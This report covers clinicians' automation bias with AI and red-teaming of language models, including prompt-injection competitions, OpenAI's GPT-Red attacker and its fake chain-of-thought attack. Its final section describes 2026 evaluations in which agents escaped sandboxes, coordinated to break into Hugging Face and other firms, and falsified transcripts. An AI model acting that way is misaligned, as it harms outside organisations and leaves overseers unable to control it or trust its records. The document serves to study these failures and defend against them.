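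*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie article on a later eye-tracking study, reports that radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared a case. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some of them never properly examined the cancer, rather than seeing it and deferring to the AI. Telling radiologists they may overrule the AI won't help much with cancers they haven't looked at.

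In a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but other human-AI experiments raise doubts about the first two.

### How a team can do worse than its AI

Suppose an AI gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician working alone would be right in 800. When they work together, she overrides 10% of the correct advice and accepts 70% of the wrong advice.

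| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | | | 800 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Clinician with AI | 810 | 30 | 840 |

The clinician corrects 30 of the AI's errors but introduces 90 of her own. Together they make 60 more errors than the AI would alone, but fewer than she would make without it.

More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, w the share of correct advice that the clinician wrongly overrides, and c the share of wrong advice that she corrects. Then

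team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The team does better than the AI alone only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the chance that the clinician corrects wrong advice, and w is the chance that she overrides correct advice. This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician must be more than nine times as likely to correct wrong advice as to override correct advice. If it is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

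*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

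When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

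Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which is reason to doubt two of Dratsch's remedies. But results varied greatly between experiments, so some designs may work despite the average. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers identify the better one only after measuring both, and its higher score may be partly luck.

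In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three averaged a small gain, but they were too few to rule out chance.

### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial did divide the work. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

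1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas. The marks stay hidden until the radiologist has read the images, and then she turns them on.
4. Radiologists recall women in the highest 1% of risk for more tests unless the AI's finding is obviously false.

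Hiding the marks should reduce automation bias, because the radiologist has to search the image herself first. It doesn't remove the bias altogether, since she can see the risk score from the start.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
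| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers and 44% fewer screen readings, with almost the same rate of false positives. This is strong evidence that the procedure saves work without detecting fewer cancers.

The results for interval cancers are harder to interpret. These cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years, are the trial's main measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they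 could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The confidence interval's upper end is 18% higher, so AI screening narrowly met that standard. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity can't show whether the extra detections helped, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of detected and interval cancers. Even if the AI had prevented no interval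 cancers, the 76 extra detections would have raised it to 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. It is more reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It used one AI system and one maker's mammography machines, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) points out that American clinics usually have a single reader, so there is no second reading to cut. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

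Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on an even larger study of everyday use, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. This fits the meta-analysis, in which AI generally improved people's performance. Nobody can compare these doctors with the AI alone, because the AI can't steer the instrument.

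### Does using AI make clinicians worse without it?

A test that lasts a few hours can't show whether months of AI use change a clinician's own skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

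This result is worrying, but Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't capture. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. This could be explained by a change in the patients, or by a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

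If the effect is real, it also complicates randomised trials. After AI was introduced, detection was 22.4% on days without it and 25.3% on days with it. If using AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, some of that apparent gain would only recover what they had lost. In principle, MASAI has the same weakness, because the same radiologists read both groups' mammograms.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline. They followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Detection without AI held steady both among doctors who had started with low rates and among those who had started with high rates. Three years is a better test of lasting change than three months, but the study covered a single centre and was not randomised.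 A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Published replies to the Polish study disagree about what a decline would mean. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement in the moment, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if nobody can cope when the tool fails. They want hospitals to measure performance both with and without AI and schedule regular practice without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically, and miss types of growth that it detects poorly. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether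 the effect is real.

Trainees may face a different risk, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". They may never develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. The Polish study can't address this, since all its doctors were experienced. An editorial on the American colonoscopy study warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. In a US survey cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

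### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law will require high-risk AI to have human supervisors who can recognise and correct its mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, says that makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
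- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

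An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to the uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The 2024 Act placed medical devices in the second group.

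Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test or specify how many errors a supervisor must catch. A manufacturer might therefore offer a reader study in which clinicians were more accurate with its AI than without it. This would show that the AI is useful but would be weak evidence of oversight. The clinician in the worked example improved from 80% to 84% with the AI while accepting 70% of its wrong advice. A manufacturer could report the improvement without mentioning how she handled the AI's errors.

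As in military tests of trust, a reader study needs enough cases where the AI is wrong, and it should report the results for those cases separately. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a study with 200 cases has about ten errors. If a radiologist corrects five, the 95% confidence interval for their true correction rate runs from 19% to 81%. With 100 errors and 50 corrections, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. Researchers can plant the extra errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but they should copy mistakes that the real system makes, or the study may measure how well clinicians catch errors they would never see in practice.

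Bad results from such a study are more informative than good ones. If radiologists accept most of the AI's wrong suggestions in a quiet room, the manufacturer needs a strong reason to expect them to do better in a busy clinic. Radiologists who reject most wrong suggestions in the study may still do worse at work, where errors are rarer and they have less time. Hospitals could check this after release by having a second clinician review a sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice, then counting how many of the AI's errors the first clinician caught.

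## Human and automated red-teaming of language models

Red-teamers try to cause errors, whereas clinicians in a reader study judge whatever errors the AI makes or the researchers plant. Red-teaming a language model mostly means writing text that might make the model break its rules, then checking what it does.

Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that its developer or user wouldn't want it to follow. The attacker can type them into the chat (direct injection) or put them in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). Indirect injection is a particular problem for agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages or editing files. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an attempt to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

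### Two ways to search

Red-teaming is a form of search, whether people or programs do it. A person writes a prompt, reads the reply, guesses why the attempt failed and tries again. She can drop an idea that isn't working or borrow one from a different field. A program generates prompts in bulk and varies the ones that score best, much as in the search for dangerous driving scenarios. Near misses on the road can be scored by measures such as time to collision, but most refusals look alike, so the program often uses another language model to rate how close each attempt came to succeeding.

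Early automated attackers were often weak. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that people who spread an attack over several messages did far better than automated attacks against several defences. The set-ups differed, so some of that gap may have come from the people's chance to hold a conversation rather than from their skill.

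### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of trials, but researchers define a trial in different ways. Suppose ten testers each make 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed.

| What counts as one trial | Successes (invented figures) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 of 2,000 | 2% |
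| One tester working on one scenario | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| One scenario, open to all the testers | 7 of 10 | 70% |

All three rates describe the same test. The second and third also rise with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. A program that gets hundreds of attempts may therefore look much stronger than a person who gets ten, even if each of its attempts is no more likely to succeed.

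Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attempts always succeed in two of 100 scenarios and never in the other 98, the success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each scenario will break only those two.

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues collected 1.8 million attacks on agents during a month-long competition in 2025. Just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. A benchmark they built from the same data had a success rate near 100% on every agent they tested. The two figures could be used to support opposite conclusions about how safe agents are.

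### Scripts and persistence on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks using records from Crucible, a website that challenges users to break protected language models. Over 13 months, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

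Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. They used automation in about 5.2% of user-challenge pairs.

The difference of 22 percentage points doesn't show how much a script would help a given user, because the two groups also differed in other ways, including persistence. The researchers had to infer from users' behaviour whether they had used a script. As a starting point, they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried five times and left would therefore usually count as a manual failure, while someone determined enough to make more than 1,000 requests would count as automated.

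Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. If the manual average is right, the automated one is closer to 70, which is still a big difference. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 70 attempts would do so 76% of the time.

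Users also chose which challenges to automate, and they disproportionately chose harder ones, since few people will write a script for something they can solve by hand in two minutes. This selection would tend to lower automation's overall success rate, although Mulla and colleagues warn that it may also exaggerate automation's benefit on the hardest challenges. The selection helps explain why successful manual attacks were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones.

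The automated group also included users who combined scripts with manual sessions, even when a manual attempt produced the solution. Users who combined the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only scripts solved 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues, who work for the company that runs Crucible, nevertheless recommend that people find promising strategies and programs explore them. These results don't demonstrate that this is good advice, though it may be. Users may have tried a second method only after the first had failed, which would make the combination look worse than it is. A better test would randomly assign users of similar skill to work by hand, with a script or with both, and give them equal time.

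### Many people against one search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain why it is difficult to compare human and automated attacks fairly. Public competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average participant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Attempts also take different amounts of time, so a program may need far more of them than a person and still finish sooner.

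One study compared human competitors with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. But the human result counts a success by any of up to several hundred people per scenario, and the search had only one run at each. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them will is over 99%. Several fresh runs per scenario would probably have raised the search's success rate too.

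Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search program. The gap between the best person and the program was about two scenarios, and people didn't put equal effort into every scenario, so the result is close to a tie.

### A public competition on 13 models

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a competition with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with staff from the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

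Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful during an ordinary task, such as editing code. In nearly all the scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of the harmful action out of the agent's final reply, since that is often all a user reads. The site disguised the models' names so that reputations wouldn't influence which models participants attacked.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors.

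Human red-teamers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They made about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but the model was probably also more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. A list of the 13 scenarios is therefore more useful to a developer than the overall success rate of 0.5%.

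These rates probably overstate how easily a real attacker would succeed. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked companies to turn off extra filters. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day could fail often even at a rate well below 0.5%.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming competitions show how defences hold up against people who keep adapting, which a fixed set of old attacks can't show. Old attacks are still useful for checking other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat the toughest available model therefore seem the best ones to keep for later tests.

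### The skill gap among testers

A few skilled participants had a large influence on the competition's results. Dziemian and colleagues looked for "universal" attacks, which work across models and scenarios with only small changes, and found five groups of them. Each of the first four groups came entirely from one person. The largest group worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios (the 41 include four from a warm-up round).

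If a company had drawn 20 testers at random from the 464, it would have had about a 16% chance of including any of those four people. The other testers might have found the same weaknesses eventually, but a small panel's failure to break a model would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

Crucible's users also varied widely. About 41% never solved a challenge, while one user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. A red-teaming report should therefore include how the organisers chose the testers and how many successes came from the best few, as well as the number of testers or hours. Planting weaknesses for testers to find would measure their skill more directly, as planted faults do for scenario reviewers.

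### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model that it had trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training method, called self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn by competing:

1. The training program picks a task for a defender, such as searching the web, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It also picks the one place that GPT-Red may alter, such as a single search result.
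2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It can repeat this before submitting a final version.
3. Automated checks give no reward for an attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task, so it can't win just by refusing to do anything.
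6. The training program adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find better ones. With only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used several defenders, which pushed GPT-Red to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. The company describes the project as the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

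### What 84% against 13% means

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against its own GPT-5.1 on a copy of Gray Swan's competition. The scenarios were not in GPT-Red's training set, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

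GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but how it compares with people is less certain. Wallace and colleagues say they removed the original human attack from each scenario and had the models write new ones. This suggests OpenAI reused attacks from the competition instead of asking people to attack GPT-5.1 again with the same tools and budget. If so, some of the human attacks may have been designed for other models.

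The 13% is also surprisingly low, given that the competition's participants broke even the toughest model in 35% of scenarios. OpenAI may have used different scenarios, or averaged over individual human attacks instead of counting every scenario that anyone broke. If it averaged, the 13% wouldn't measure what a group of people could do together.

GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training performed about as well as the human testers when it could write only one attack. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people may therefore come from practice on the target rather than from its training.

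Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human testers, who may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that it missed. Appen, a data-services company, likewise argues that the result applies to one set of predefined scenarios and isn't a general ranking.

Two further tests were closer to real use. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

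### Does training against GPT-Red make models safer?

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the new model in the copied competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts worked. Help Net Security reports a failure rate of 0.05% for direct injections. Even at that rate, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one successful attack.

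A model trained to resist GPT-Red should do well against GPT-Red, but it may not resist a different attacker. OpenAI partly tested this by keeping some kinds of task and some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. It did better than earlier OpenAI models, but its failure rate was still far higher than the 0.05%.

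GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded human attack from the 2025 competition. But people wrote those attacks for older models, and nobody revised them after seeing how the new one responded. To find out how well GPT-5.6 resists human attackers, OpenAI would need to let skilled testers attack it directly.

OpenAI designed the attacker, chose the target, ran the comparison with people and sells the model that benefited. No outside team appears to have repeated the comparison, and any team would need OpenAI's help to do so because the company keeps GPT-Red internal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, will assess the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. These organisations could check the result if OpenAI gave them access to GPT-Red, the scenarios and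 the scoring records.

### Who finds new kinds of attack?

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack its researchers hadn't seen before. Some models write notes to themselves, called a chain of thought, while they work on a problem. GPT-Red inserted text that looked like these notes, and the target model treated it as its own reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9% of the time.

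People had probably already used the same broad approach. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts. A language model assigned the labels, so the human versions may have been cruder than GPT-Red's. Wallace and colleagues say they discovered the attack independently, at about the same time as other researchers. GPT-Red may have contributed more by refining the approach until it worked almost every time than by inventing it.

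This fits what OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review about GPT-Red, which they described as extremely persistent in finding the most effective version of an attack. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks. Human testers are probably most useful in these areas for now, though OpenAI plans to train it on them too.

People also decide what counts as harm. GPT-Red can look for ways to make an agent leak data because somebody decided that leaking data was a failure and set up a task in which it could happen. If nobody thinks to test whether a medical chatbot discourages frightened patients from seeing a doctor, millions of automated attempts to steal data won't reveal it. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that automation tools can't settle what kinds of flaw testers should look for.

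### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can easily check whether an agent deleted a file or sent a message. It is harder to decide whether an answer is biased, or whether a vague description of something dangerous would help anyone cause harm.

CSET describes how organisers judged reports of flaws at a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. They defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description. Because a model's output is partly random, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad result, not just that it had done so once. A team of judges evaluated every report by hand over the weekend. CSET concludes that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective, so companies that automate red-teaming will probably still need human experts. It doesn't report how often the judges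 agreed with each other.

Hundreds of thousands of attempts are too many to judge this way, so Gray Swan's competition relied on software. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. Each score had to exceed 7 for the attack to count. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. They scored each attack only once. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

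Automated judges can also misdirect an attacker's training. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous instructions, where the judge would record a violation that a person might not. Rewarding an attacker for such cases trains it to confuse the judge instead of finding real weaknesses.

As models become harder to break, a larger share of reported successes are false. If only five of 10,000 attempts succeed and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the failures, about 95% of the reported successes will be false. Something similar happened when OpenAI reran the old human attacks on GPT-5.6. The scoring showed one success, but a person who inspected it found that the grader had made a mistake.

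Judges can also miss real successes. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues analysed, people reviewed appeals from contestants who thought the software had wrongly marked their attempts as failures. Appeals help correct these errors, but contestants have no reason to appeal against a success they didn't deserve.

### A combined procedure

People and programs have different strengths, so a team could divide the work like this:

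1. Experts in the product and its users decide which harms matter and write down what would count as each one, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Skilled testers explore freely until they find a class of attack that sometimes works.
3. A program creates variants of the attack and runs each one several times against different models and tasks.
4. An automated judge labels the results.
5. People audit the reported successes and a random sample of the reported failures, without seeing the judge's labels. Two people review each ambiguous case.
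6. Developers fix the weakness, using some variants for training and keeping others back to test the fix. The testers then look for a different class.

Suppose testers find that an agent sometimes obeys instructions in shared calendar entries. A program runs 5,000 variants of the attack, and the judge labels 200 of them successes. Reviewers audit those 200 and confirm 150. They also check 300 of the 4,800 reported failures and find that three, or 1%, were successes, which suggests that the judge missed about 48 in all. The corrected estimate is 198 successes, or about 4% of the variants.

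The total is close to the judge's original 200 only because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Because the sample contained only three mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for missed successes is wide, from about 10 to 139, and the true success rate could be from 3.2% to 5.8%. The team could narrow this range by checking more of the reported failures, especially those the judge scored just below its threshold. If the team samples those more heavily, it has to reweight the results, as with crashes in modified traffic.

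The 4% applies only to variants of the calendar attack. It doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail against a class of attack that nobody has found, so the testers' search in the second step matters even when the program's results look good.

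## Agent tests too large for people to watch: the evaluations of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations without being told to. This happened during routine tests, not red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The agents ran for long periods, sometimes in their thousands, so people mostly learned what had happened from alerts and records.

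### How an agent evaluation runs

An agent evaluation starts with a task, such as fixing a faulty program or finding a hidden piece of text on a mock company network. The agent gets tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop it from affecting anything outside. A transcript records the agent's actions, the tools' output and often the agent's chain of thought. At the end, a scorer determines whether the agent succeeded. The scorer is the test oracle and is often a program, such as one that checks whether the agent submitted the hidden text.

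People can catch a problem when they build the task and the sandbox, when they watch a run live, when the agent has to ask before it takes certain actions, or when they read the transcript afterwards. UK AISI argues for reading transcripts because two agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they misreport their progress or do something disruptive. A pass rate can also hide a bug that made the task harder than its designers intended.

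### Who noticed what at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack software. Some of the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

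The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The technical report from OpenAI shows that people had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | The messaging continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
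| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged activity that responders linked to ExploitGym | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
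| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack |

On 27 June, people noticed the failure but misjudged it. It was harder to judge than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking skill produces activity that resembles an attack. But the responders already knew that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messaging or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

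The design of the test also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task has only illegitimate options left. METR points out that it isn't always easy to tell whether a task is possible, but experts can at least look into it before a test, without time pressure.

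### Reading the records afterwards

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. One person spending 30 seconds on each of 70,000 messages and files would need about 580 hours. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and about 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

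METR therefore had AI agents search the records and pick out passages for people to check. These analysis agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't realise for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and one described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

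METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Both claims seem right, so the report's overall account is more trustworthy than its individual anecdotes.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, all small-scale and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records. A test team needs at least one record that the agent can't alter.

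The two reports also give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Better protection for the solutions would remove the first motive but not the second.

### Tests that people wrongly thought were isolated

Anthropic started reviewing its own evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments. A misconfiguration in another company's test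 environment had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

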